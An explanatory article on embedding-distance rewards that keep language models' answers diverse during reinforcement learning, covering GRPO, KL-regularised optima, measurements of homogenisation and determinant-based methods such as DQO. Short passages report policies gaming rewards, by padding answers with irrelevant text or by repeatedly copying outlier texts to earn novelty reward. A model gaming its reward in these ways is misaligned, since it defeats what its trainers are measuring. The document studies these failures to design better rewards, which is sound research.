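# Embedding-distance rewards for keeping a language model's answers diverse during reinforcement learning

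## Why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers alike

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

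Reinforcement learning, the last round of training, makes models better at mathematics, at code and at pleasing their users. It also tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, which is called homogenisation. Someone who asks a trained model the same open question ten times will often get only two or three different answers, worded in ten ways. Embedding-distance rewards are one attempt to prevent this. They give extra reward during training to responses that lie far apart in a numerical representation of their content.

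### One step of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used training method. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses, usually 4 to 16. If a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, an outcome reward gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For responses that a program can't check this way, such as poems or advice, a trained network called a reward model scores the quality of the whole response.

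GRPO then compares each response with its group. If response i earned the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of the first response, lowers that of the last and leaves those of the middle two roughly unchanged. A clipping rule limits how far one step can move the policy.

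With the division, rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 yield exactly the same four advantages, so a difference in score that no reader would notice pushes the policy as hard as a large one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the division from their method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards.

Left to itself, this procedure could carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. So most versions add a penalty, and the full objective becomes

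maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from the policy. The ratio π/π₀ is how many times as likely a response is under the policy as under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

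### Why the best possible policy is narrow

Suppose training succeeded perfectly. The distribution p that maximises this objective has an exact form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: treat the probability of each response as a variable, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative to zero. The result is

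p(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The optimum is the reference model, reweighted by an exponential of the reward. For two responses a and b the constant of proportionality cancels:

p(a)/p(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the odds in favour of the better-scoring response grow by a factor of about 22,000. Even if the other response were a thousand times more likely under the reference model, the better-scoring one would be about 22 times more likely at the optimum. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 2.7. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.001 as its example of weak regularisation. At that value, the optimum is in effect a single answer, so a model can lose its diversity even when training works as intended.

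Researchers disagree about what causes this narrowing. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence. With the "reverse" form, a policy can cover one good answer and leave out the rest with little penalty, while the "forward" form penalises every good answer left out. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition transfers poorly to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. On their analysis, the choice of direction changes the target distribution, and under common settings both directions yield a target with a single peak. If they are right, the solution is to change the reward, as a distance reward does.

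When a and b earn the same reward, the exponential in the formula equals 1, so the optimum keeps the odds the reference model gave them. An answer that started out four times as likely as an equally good one stays four times as likely, whatever the value of β. Actual training, unlike the exact optimum, makes such imbalances worse.

### How chance picks a winner among equals

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, X and Y, each with a probability of 40%, and the policy is wrong the rest of the time. A group of eight responses might contain four X, two Y and two errors. Every correct response gets the same advantage, about 0.58, but four responses reinforce X and only two reinforce Y. The update makes X somewhat more likely than Y, so the next group will probably contain more X than Y, and the gap grows.

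*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that with outcome rewards and no KL penalty, every policy that is always correct maximizes the objective, whether it spreads its probability over a hundred solutions or puts all of it on one. Since the objective doesn't favor any of these policies, the dynamics of sampling determine which one training reaches. An answer that becomes rare enough drops out of the training signal. Even at a probability of 1%, an answer appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and in the other 92% it loses probability to the answers that did appear.

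They tested the account on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three began equally likely, the policy still collapsed towards one of them in all five runs. Which one was arbitrary, with one output winning three runs and the other two winning one each. When the three began with probabilities in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the most likely one won every time. The toy leaves out a lot. Each of its outputs has its own adjustable number, whereas in a language model an update to one answer also shifts similar ones. Also, in GRPO, once every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the policy. This rarely happens with reward models, because their scores seldom tie exactly.

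*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) also concludes that a model's answers become alike, but for a different reason. Lochab and colleagues find that the average update favours whichever solution is already most likely. In the second analysis, GRPO is neutral between correct solutions on average, and the randomness of finite batches alone makes the policy drift until it settles on one solution or a few. This resembles genetic drift in small populations, where one variant of a gene takes over without being any fitter.

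A KL penalty counteracts this by discouraging the model from abandoning answers that the reference model favoured. But according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse, and the penalty needs careful tuning to prevent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also predicts, qualitatively, that a small penalty weight β risks collapse in any real model, which can only approximate the optimum. Giving one valid answer every time is easy to learn, because the model needs only a single favoured token at each position. Keeping the reference model's whole range of valid answers while excluding every invalid one is much harder, and when β is small, a slight gain in validity outweighs any loss of range.

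### How alike the answers become

In an early measurement, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of a model's summaries. Later work has covered more models and more kinds of question. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) put 1,100 prompts to 20 models, drew ten answers to each prompt and counted how many were really different. A trained classifier counted two answers as the same if someone who had read one would gain little from the other. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers out of ten, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76 and Llama-3.1-8B 5.24. Larger models often gave fewer different answers than smaller models in the same family. Google's Gemma 2, for example, fell from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. For 100 of the prompts, the researchers also wrote eight answers themselves. Their answers were more varied than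 those of most of the models, even though they were a small group from a single institution.

Those figures come from finished models, so they don't show which stage of training narrowed the answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way before and after training it with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model for quality. The number of different answers out of ten fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The share of distinct four-word sequences, a standard measure of varied wording, barely changed, from 93.9% to 92.8%. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of different answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31, while the wording became slightly more varied. That model's answers were less varied to begin with. Before this training, it answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked to name one shop for a leather wallet.

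The other common way of measuring likeness uses embeddings. A frozen model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The encoder has been trained so that texts with related meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and so a distance of 0.2, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have a distance of 1. Cosine distance depends only on direction, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change its distance from other vectors.

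In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8, a distance below 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Comparison with random pairs makes the result look starker than it is, because random pairs mostly answer different questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much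 of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same register, but not all of it, because the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes its random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that homogenisation is real, without using embeddings. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. It is unknown whether people's answers would be much more varied. People might often choose the river too, since it is a very old metaphor, and a small attempt to collect human answers failed because most of the submissions seemed to come from language models.

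Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more alike. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the location, genre, main character and other features varied. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories, but the instruction-tuned versions of these models wrote less varied stories as size increased. When the team ran supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, training on more examples reduced variety. A policy may therefore have lost much of its variety before reinforcement learning begins, and the exact optimum described above would preserve the resulting imbalance among answers.

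### When a narrower model gives more usable answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, object to measuring diversity without regard to quality, because random tokens are as diverse as text can be. Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all of those inputs. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled. Models tuned on preferences, including those trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher than both pretrained models and models that were trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

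Shypula and colleagues report that tuned models were less diverse than pretrained models among valid programs only, but wrote enough additional valid programs to more than make up for it. As an invented example, suppose each model writes 100 programs. Of the pretrained model's programs, 20 run, and 18 of those are different. Of the tuned model's programs, 80 run, and 40 of those are different. The tuned model is more repetitive among its valid programs but still produces more than twice as many different ones.

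In an earlier abstract, Shypula and colleagues reported that preference tuning reduces variety in vocabulary and syntax. In the later version, they limit this finding to code and report that tuned models used *more* varied wording in creative writing. The creative-writing result agrees with what happened to the 70-billion-parameter model under GRPO, and suggests that vocabulary is a poor measure of homogenisation.

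The result narrows the complaint that reinforcement learning makes answers alike, but doesn't refute it. Training can make many more programs valid if a pretrained model often writes broken ones. But when a model already gives acceptable answers to nearly every request, further training reduces variety with nothing to offset the loss. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost more than half of its different answers, seems much closer to this second case.

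### What a distance reward adds

The obvious countermeasure is to reward randomness by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. When Lochab and colleagues tried this in a toy setting, the bonus moved probability onto wrong answers as readily as onto neglected right ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best setting raised the average chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts from 81.85% to 82.04%.

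A distance reward is more selective about the kind of variety it encourages. After the policy samples a group of responses, the encoder embeds each one, and the training code gives it a score that increases with its cosine distance from the others or from a fixed set of texts. The code combines that score with the quality reward and computes advantages from the result. Suppose three responses in a group use a river metaphor and one uses a thief metaphor, and all four are of equal quality. Under GRPO alone, all four advantages are zero. With a distance reward, the thief response is further from the rest, so its advantage is positive and the other three are negative. The distance reward therefore breaks the tie in favour of the rarer answer, where chance would otherwise have favoured the more common one. When quality scores differ slightly, the distance reward can offset a gap that the exponential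 would have turned into odds of thousands to one.

It may seem roundabout to route this through a reward. Distance is a smooth function of the embeddings, and neural networks ordinarily learn by following the slope of such functions back to their own weights. The obstacle is the text in between. To write a response, the policy computes probabilities and then draws one definite token after another. A tiny change in the weights changes those probabilities smoothly, but the drawn text either stays exactly the same or jumps to a different token, so there is no slope to follow from the encoder back to the policy. Reinforcement learning gets round the gap with the policy gradient, which Lochab and colleagues write as the average of

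R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ is taken only of the log-probability that the policy gave to its own response y to the prompt x, which the policy can compute exactly. The reward R is a number that scales this gradient. It can come from a program that checks arithmetic, a person or a frozen encoder, and the process that produces it doesn't need to be differentiable.

The policy learns only from the responses it samples. If all eight responses in a group recommend the same shop in the same words, every distance is zero and every response gets the same score, so the distance reward does not favour any of them. The reward can make a rare answer more likely once it has been sampled, but it cannot direct the policy towards an answer that no sample contained. The update also does not depend on why a response was distant, so a new idea and an odd turn of phrase with the same score are reinforced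 equally.

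## Measuring one response's distance from the others

Designing a distance reward requires four choices, in order: which text to embed, which encoder to use, what to compare the embedding with, and how to reduce the distances to one number. The last two matter most. Two common formulas can give different results for which answer in a group is the most unusual, and one plausible combination of choices rewards a model for repeating itself.

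### Which text to embed

Many recent models write out hidden reasoning before the answer that the user sees. If the code embeds both together, two responses that recommend the same shop can be far apart because the model reasoned differently in each. The training method for open-ended requests in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) embeds only the final answer.

Correct responses to a mathematics problem all reach the same answer, so the reasoning is the part worth comparing. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) therefore extracts the reasoning from each response and embeds only that. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) embeds the whole response, which probably makes little difference because a response to a mathematics problem is mostly reasoning.

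### Encoders and what they cut off

The encoders are mostly small, freely available models. Chen and colleagues chose jina-embeddings-v2-small-en, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, because it was small enough that they didn't have to change their other training settings. They also repeated the training with a second encoder and found similar gains. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) trains with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and evaluates with an encoder from a different family, so that a policy can't score well just by fitting the encoder used in training. A later section discusses whether any of these encoders captures differences in meaning.

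Every encoder has a maximum input length and ignores anything beyond it. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular encoder for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, it cuts off input after 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 English words, according to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* model card. The configuration file in Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* repository sets the same limit. However, a user called luciancap001 pointed out in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512* that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into word pieces, has a separate limit of 512. The cut-off therefore depends on how a programmer loads the model.

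The input limit doesn't matter for one-line answers, but it matters a great deal for stories. Two stories with the same first 400 words and opposite endings would have identical embeddings under either limit, and so a distance of zero. Two essays that open differently and then give the same advice would seem more different than they are. The training stories in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) average about 500 words, so all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would process less than half of a typical one at its default limit, though the paper used other encoders. The limit is also a second reason to delete hidden reasoning, because a long stretch of reasoning before the answer would fill the encoder's input.

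### What to compare it with

The simplest comparison set is the response's own group. The samples already exist, nothing needs to be stored between steps, and the scores adjust as the policy changes. If thief metaphors become more common than river metaphors, the river metaphors start to receive higher rewards. The drawback is that a group is a small sample. If a policy gives two answers equally often, about 29% of groups of eight will split 6 to 2 or more unevenly, and the distance reward will then favour whichever answer is rarer in that group. These errors sometimes favour one answer and sometimes the other, so they should cancel out over many steps.

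A second option is to compare each response with everything the policy generated earlier in training. Cosine novelty rewards for language models started this way. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) wanted an automated chatbot tester to produce as wide a range of texts as possible, so they kept every text it had written and rewarded each new one for being unlike them. Comparing with all earlier texts suits that purpose because the product is the whole collection. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to mathematics. They keep a separate memory for each problem, so they compare a solution only with other solutions to the same problem. They also add the current group to the memory and give the reward only to correct solutions.

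Unlike distance from the current group, distance from past responses stops favouring rare answers once the memory holds an example of every kind. Each new response then lies close to something in the memory and earns almost nothing, however rare that kind of answer has become in the current group. Unless the code discards old entries, the model can start drifting by chance towards a single kind of answer again, and the reward will no longer counteract it.

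Albalak and colleagues also use a fixed set of answers from a reference model. Before training, they sample eight answers to each prompt from the initial model, and during training they reward new responses for their distance from those eight. They call this distance deviation. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not how much its responses differ from one another. If all eight responses in a group use the same strange metaphor and lie 0.4 from the initial model's answers, each has a high deviation, but a user who asks eight times gets one idea. Because their scores are equal, deviation does nothing to spread them out. Albalak and colleagues therefore combine it with distance within the group.

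Deviation also doesn't fit the problem described in the previous section well. When reinforcement learning has narrowed the answers, the initial model was more varied than the trained one, and a policy that recovered the initial model's full range would earn little reward for it. Deviation better suits the goal of Albalak and colleagues, which is creativity, defined partly as producing what the model wouldn't have produced before. If the aim is only to prevent homogenisation, the group is the better comparison set.

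### From many distances to one number

Let d(yᵢ, yⱼ) be the cosine distance between responses i and j in a group of G. The mean distance of response i is

Dᵢ = [1 / (G − 1)] · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over every j other than i

and its nearest-neighbour distance is

Nᵢ = the smallest d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over every j other than i

When the reward uses a history or a reference set, the other texts come from there instead of the group. Albalak and colleagues use the mean distance in training, with distances capped at 1. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses the distance to the nearest neighbour in groups of six, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues subtract the highest cosine similarity from 1, which gives the nearest-neighbour distance. Chen and colleagues add up a response's similarities to the rest of its group. This total equals (G − 1)(1 − Dᵢ), so it gives the same information as the mean distance.

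In the simplest cases, the two formulas agree. Suppose that in the previous section's group of three river metaphors and one thief metaphor, the river metaphors are 0.1 from each other and the thief metaphor is 0.3 from each of them. The thief metaphor then scores higher than each river metaphor on both mean distance (0.3 versus 0.17) and nearest-neighbour distance (0.3 versus 0.1).

A group of eight might instead contain six river metaphors and two thief metaphors, with a distance of 0.1 between any two responses that share a metaphor and 0.3 between any two that don't. The mean distance is 0.27 for a thief response and 0.16 for a river response, so the thief responses still get a higher reward. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0.1 for all eight, so under that measure the thief metaphor loses its advantage once it appears twice, even though the river metaphor is three times as common. If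 the two thief responses were word-for-word copies, their nearest-neighbour distance would be 0, and the update would make the thief metaphor less likely and the river metaphor more likely.

That seems a serious weakness in a reward meant to protect rare answers, but the mean has weaknesses too. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses the nearest neighbour because one outlier can raise the mean distance of responses that are copies of each other. If seven responses in a group of eight are identical and the eighth's embedding is at right angles to theirs, each of the seven has a mean distance of 0.14, all of it due to the eighth, but a nearest-neighbour distance of 0. The mean can also give high scores to a group with only two distinct answers, a problem the next section discusses.

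The choice of measure also depends on whether it is used for training or evaluation. Albalak and colleagues train on mean deviation but evaluate with the distance to the closest of 64 reference answers. The evaluation is stricter because a response can be far from the reference answers on average and still be a near copy of one of them.

### How averaging over history rewards repetition

The mean's weakness is worst when the comparison set is a long history. Suppose a policy has written 100 texts, 99 with the same embedding and one outlier whose embedding is at right angles to it. If the policy now copies the outlier, the copy is at distance 1 from 99 texts and distance 0 from one, so its mean distance is 0.99, an almost perfect novelty score for a duplicate. A copy of one of the other 99 would score 0.01. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0 for either copy.

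The policy can keep earning this reward for a long time. When the history contains m texts at the outlier's position, the next copy scores 99 / (99 + m), which is still 0.9 when m is 11. Copying the outlier scores higher than copying the common text until the history contains 99 of each.

Hong and colleagues' reward has this weakness. For a new text x it is

B(x) = −Σ cos(x, x′), summed over every earlier text x′

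The formula as printed adds the similarities instead of averaging them, so each further copy of the outlier lowers the outlier's score by a full point. This doesn't change the ranking. In the example, a copy of the outlier scores −1 and a copy of the common text scores −99.

In *DiveR-CT* (2025, preprint 2024), Zhao, Xu and colleagues proved that under the averaged version, if a policy repeats its latest text almost exactly after t earlier ones, the reward can fall by no more than about 2/(t + 1). That is at most 0.02 after 100 texts and 0.0002 after 10,000, so the penalty for repetition shrinks as training continues. They also report seeing this in practice, with a policy that kept returning to the same outliers.

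Their correction averages over only the k most similar earlier texts, with k = 16. In the example, a strict nearest-neighbour distance would give the first copy of the outlier a score of 0. With k = 16, that copy has one identical neighbour and 15 at distance 1, so it still scores 0.94. Each further copy lowers the score by one sixteenth, until it reaches 0 once the history contains 16 texts at that position. A policy can therefore gain reward from repeating an outlier only for a short while, regardless of the length of the history.

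The same arithmetic makes the mean fairly safe within a group. In a group of eight, each response has only seven others, so a single copy of an outlier lowers the outlier's mean distance by up to one seventh. The policy also generates a new group at every step, so if it begins to produce the outlier regularly, the next groups will contain more copies and the outlier's score will drop at once.

### Weighting a preference loss by deviation

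Chung and colleagues use embedding distance without any reinforcement learning. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed collection of response pairs. In each pair, one response to the prompt is the winner and the other the loser. DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to that of the loser, measuring both against a reference model. Chung and colleagues' change is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight δ:

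loss = −δ · log σ( β · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here w is the winner, l is the loser, and π₀ is the reference model, which is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. When δ = 1 for every pair, this is ordinary DPO. The same weighting is also applied to a related method, odds ratio preference optimization.

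Each pair's weight depends on the winner's deviation, which here means its mean cosine distance from all the other responses to the same prompt in the dataset, not from a reference model's answers. The method rescales the deviations for each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then multiplies them by a constant so that they add up to the number of responses. For example, four stories with mean distances of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40 have rescaled deviations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and weights of 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. A pair won by the most unusual story therefore has four times the influence of a pair won by the second most typical one. A pair won by the most typical story has no effect on training because its weight is 0.

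Zero weights become a problem when a prompt has few responses, because they then remove a larger share of the pairs. With at most four responses per prompt, Chung and colleagues saw quality fall. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored it but reduced diversity somewhat. With only two responses, the method has no effect, because each is equally far from the other, so both get a weight of 1 and the loss reverts to ordinary DPO. The training stories come from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a shared prompt, and at least half of the 95,805 prompts have just two stories. Any effect on diversity must come from the remaining prompts, some of which have hundreds.

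They compute deviation with two encoders, a content encoder and a style encoder trained to recognise whether the same person wrote two texts. To reward both kinds of difference, they multiply the square roots of the two rescaled deviations, so a story that is the most typical in either content or style gets a combined weight of 0.

This differs from a distance reward in online reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new responses at every step. Chung and colleagues' distances are between stories that people wrote and are fixed before training starts, so the weights don't change if the policy's own stories become alike. The weights also can't be negative. A low weight makes the model learn less from a typical winner but never pushes that winner's probability down, whereas in GRPO with a distance reward, a typical response of average quality gets a negative advantage. The fixed dataset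 offers some protection, because Reddit votes have already decided which story wins each pair, so a story can't win by being odd. Chung and colleagues left online training to future work. Albalak and colleagues later built an online version as a baseline, which multiplies a response's quality score by its mean distance from its group.

### What it costs to run

Chung and colleagues need to embed each story only once, while an online method has to embed every new response, which adds a modest amount of time and memory. When Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, the distance calculation lengthened a training step from about 84 seconds to about 90 and raised memory use on each GPU by 1.4%. Computing the weights from the finished embeddings took about 44 millionths of a second per prompt, so nearly all of the extra time was spent computing the embeddings. Doubling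 a group from eight responses to sixteen raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120, but comparing them still takes very little computation relative to generating the text.

The other comparison sets require extra memory or computation. A history of 500,000 embeddings, at 384 numbers each, takes up roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Albalak and colleagues' reference set needs eight answers to each of 21,075 prompts, or 168,600 responses before training begins. The encoder can add more overhead than either. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* uses one with 4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model Chen and colleagues were training, so their figure of six seconds a step is probably near the low end.

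## Scoring the spread of a whole group

Averaging the distance over every pair of responses is one way to measure how varied a group is. The average can be high even when the group contains only two different answers, so a policy trained to raise it may settle on those two. Several teams have therefore scored groups by volume, to which repeated answers add little. This solves the two-answer problem in principle, but its practical benefit is less certain, partly because the adjustment that makes volume stable enough for training also makes it less sensitive.

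### Why two answers can be enough

Most of the methods below scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings is simply their dot product. Let μ be the policy's average embedding for a prompt, with each possible response weighted by its probability. If the policy draws two responses independently, with embeddings e and e′, the expected distance between them is

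E[1 − e · e′] = 1 − μ · μ = 1 − |μ|²

This holds because the average dot product of two independent draws equals the dot product of their averages. A group's mean distance averages over many such pairs, so it has the same expected value as a single pair's distance. That value depends only on the length of the policy's average embedding. A policy that gives two different answers therefore gets the same expected score as one that gives two hundred, if their average embeddings have the same length.

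Suppose a policy gives m different answers equally often, and any two different answers have a cosine of c. Two draws differ with probability 1 − 1/m, and when they differ their distance is 1 − c, so the expected score is

(1 − c) · (1 − 1/m)

Two answers whose embeddings are at right angles score 0.5, and so do six answers with pairwise cosines of 0.4. If the pairwise cosines are 0.5, the score stays below 0.5 no matter how many answers there are. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by alternating between two very different answers than by giving dozens of moderately different ones.

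### Spread as volume

Mean pairwise cosine distance can rank a group with two distinct answers above a group with four. In group A, four responses form two identical pairs whose embeddings are at right angles to each other. Two of the six distances are 0 and the other four are 1, so the mean is 0.667. Group B has four different answers with pairwise cosines of 0.4, so every distance is 0.6 and the mean is also 0.6.

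Scoring the group with a determinant reverses the ranking. The square table L holds the cosine of every pair of embeddings, with one row and one column per response and 1s on the diagonal. Its determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the embeddings. For two responses with cosine c, the box is a parallelogram and the determinant is 1 − c². The embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, so their determinant is 0.36, the square of the parallelogram's area of 0.6. Each further response multiplies the determinant by the square of its embedding's distance from the space that the earlier embeddings span. For a copy of an earlier response that distance is zero, so the determinant becomes zero.

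| Score | Group A: two identical pairs at right angles | Group B: four answers with pairwise cosines of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| det L | 0 | 0.475 |
| log det(L + I) | 2.20 | 2.57 |

The last row is a softened version for use in training, which the next part explains. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with sorting programs. Three versions of quicksort have nearly parallel embeddings, so they span almost no volume, while three programs that each use a different algorithm span a large volume.

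The plain determinant is too strict as a training signal, because a group with seven different answers and one exact repeat scores zero, the same as a group of eight identical answers.

### What DQO optimises

The best-known method based on the determinant is Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. For each prompt x, the policy samples k responses, four by default, and DQO maximises the expected value of

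Σ r(x, yᵢ) + α · log det L − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is a reward model's score for one response, α weights spread relative to quality, and log is the natural logarithm. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. DQO uses a reward model even for mathematics, because policies rewarded only for correct final answers learned to pad their responses with irrelevant text.

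When α equals β, the exact optimum has a geometric form. If each embedding is scaled by the square root of π₀(y) · exp(r/α), its direction represents the response's content and its length reflects the response's quality. The optimum then picks each group with probability proportional to the determinant of its scaled embeddings, so groups of good responses that point in different directions are the most likely.

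However, no ordinary policy can reach this optimum, because a policy draws each response independently, while the formula describes a distribution over whole groups in which the presence of one response makes similar ones less likely. Suppose there are two equally good answers, with embeddings at right angles, and each group has two responses. Sampling from the formula's distribution always gives one of each answer, but independent draws do so at most half the time. Getting such groups requires choosing the responses together. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* does this without training, by drawing a large pool of responses and then selecting a subset with probability proportional to its determinant. DQO can only move the policy towards a distribution whose independent draws tend to differ.

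### Why DQO adds the identity matrix

Two identical answers make det L zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a policy ever repeats itself word for word, which is common with short answers, the expected value of log det L is therefore minus infinity, however varied the policy otherwise is. Near-copies produce finite but very negative scores, which outweigh the quality reward. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found that training on this version was unstable and worked only with a carefully chosen α.

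They therefore replace L with L + I, where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The effect is easiest to see through the eigenvalues of L. These are k numbers, none of them negative, that measure how far the embeddings extend along k perpendicular directions. They always add up to k, and the determinant is their product. Adding I raises each of them by 1, so

log det(L + I) = Σ log(1 + λᵢ)

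A direction the group doesn't cover now contributes log 1 = 0 instead of minus infinity. If all k responses are identical, one eigenvalue is k and the rest are 0, so the score is log(1 + k). If all k are at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is k · log 2. For a group of four, the score therefore runs from 1.61 to 2.77. The paper gives a wider range, from 0 to k. Group A has eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so it scores log 9, or 2.20. Group B has one eigenvalue of 2.2 and three of 0.6, so it scores 2.57.

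This stability makes the score worse at distinguishing groups. Under the plain determinant, group A scores zero, so any four answers with linearly independent embeddings score higher. Under log det(L + I), four answers with equal pairwise cosines score higher than group A only if those cosines are below about 0.70, which is roughly the median cosine that Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas for the same prompt.

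The comparison favors group A because the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt are rarely at right angles. If the two identical pairs instead have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and the four different answers have pairwise cosines of 0.71, mean distance still ranks the two pairs higher, by 0.33 to 0.29. But log det(L + I) ranks the four different answers higher, by 2.18 to 2.08, so it still corrects the ranking at realistic similarities, though by a small margin.

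### Dividing the credit among responses

A score for the whole group can't simply be added to every member's reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a bonus that every response receives cancels out, as Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*. Each response needs its own share. DQO gives response i the difference that its presence makes, called leave-one-out credit:

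cᵢ = log det(L + I) − log det(L₋ᵢ + I)

L₋ᵢ is the table of cosines without response i, and the identity matrix in the second term shrinks to match. The policy then trains on r(x, yᵢ) + α · cᵢ. Subtracting the score of the other responses removes a source of noise, and it doesn't bias the update because that score doesn't depend on response i.

The possible range of this credit follows from a standard identity. Let S be the sum of eⱼeⱼᵀ over all the other responses, a matrix that records how heavily they cover each direction. Then

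cᵢ = log[1 + eᵢᵀ(I + S)⁻¹eᵢ]

The eigenvalues of S are non-negative and add up to k − 1, so each lies between 0 and k − 1. The eigenvalues of I + S therefore lie between 1 and k, and those of its inverse between 1/k and 1. Since eᵢ has length 1, the term added to 1 also lies between 1/k and 1, so the credit lies between log((k + 1)/k) and log 2. It reaches the lower limit when all the responses are identical and the upper limit when response i is at right angles to all the others.

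For a group of four, the credit ranges from 0.22 to 0.69. The upper limit doesn't grow with the size of the group. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, prove a more general upper limit that reduces to log 2, or 0.69, under DQO's settings. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prove only that the credit lies between 0 and log(1 + k), or 1.61 for a group of four, and describe the upper limit as growing slowly with the group.

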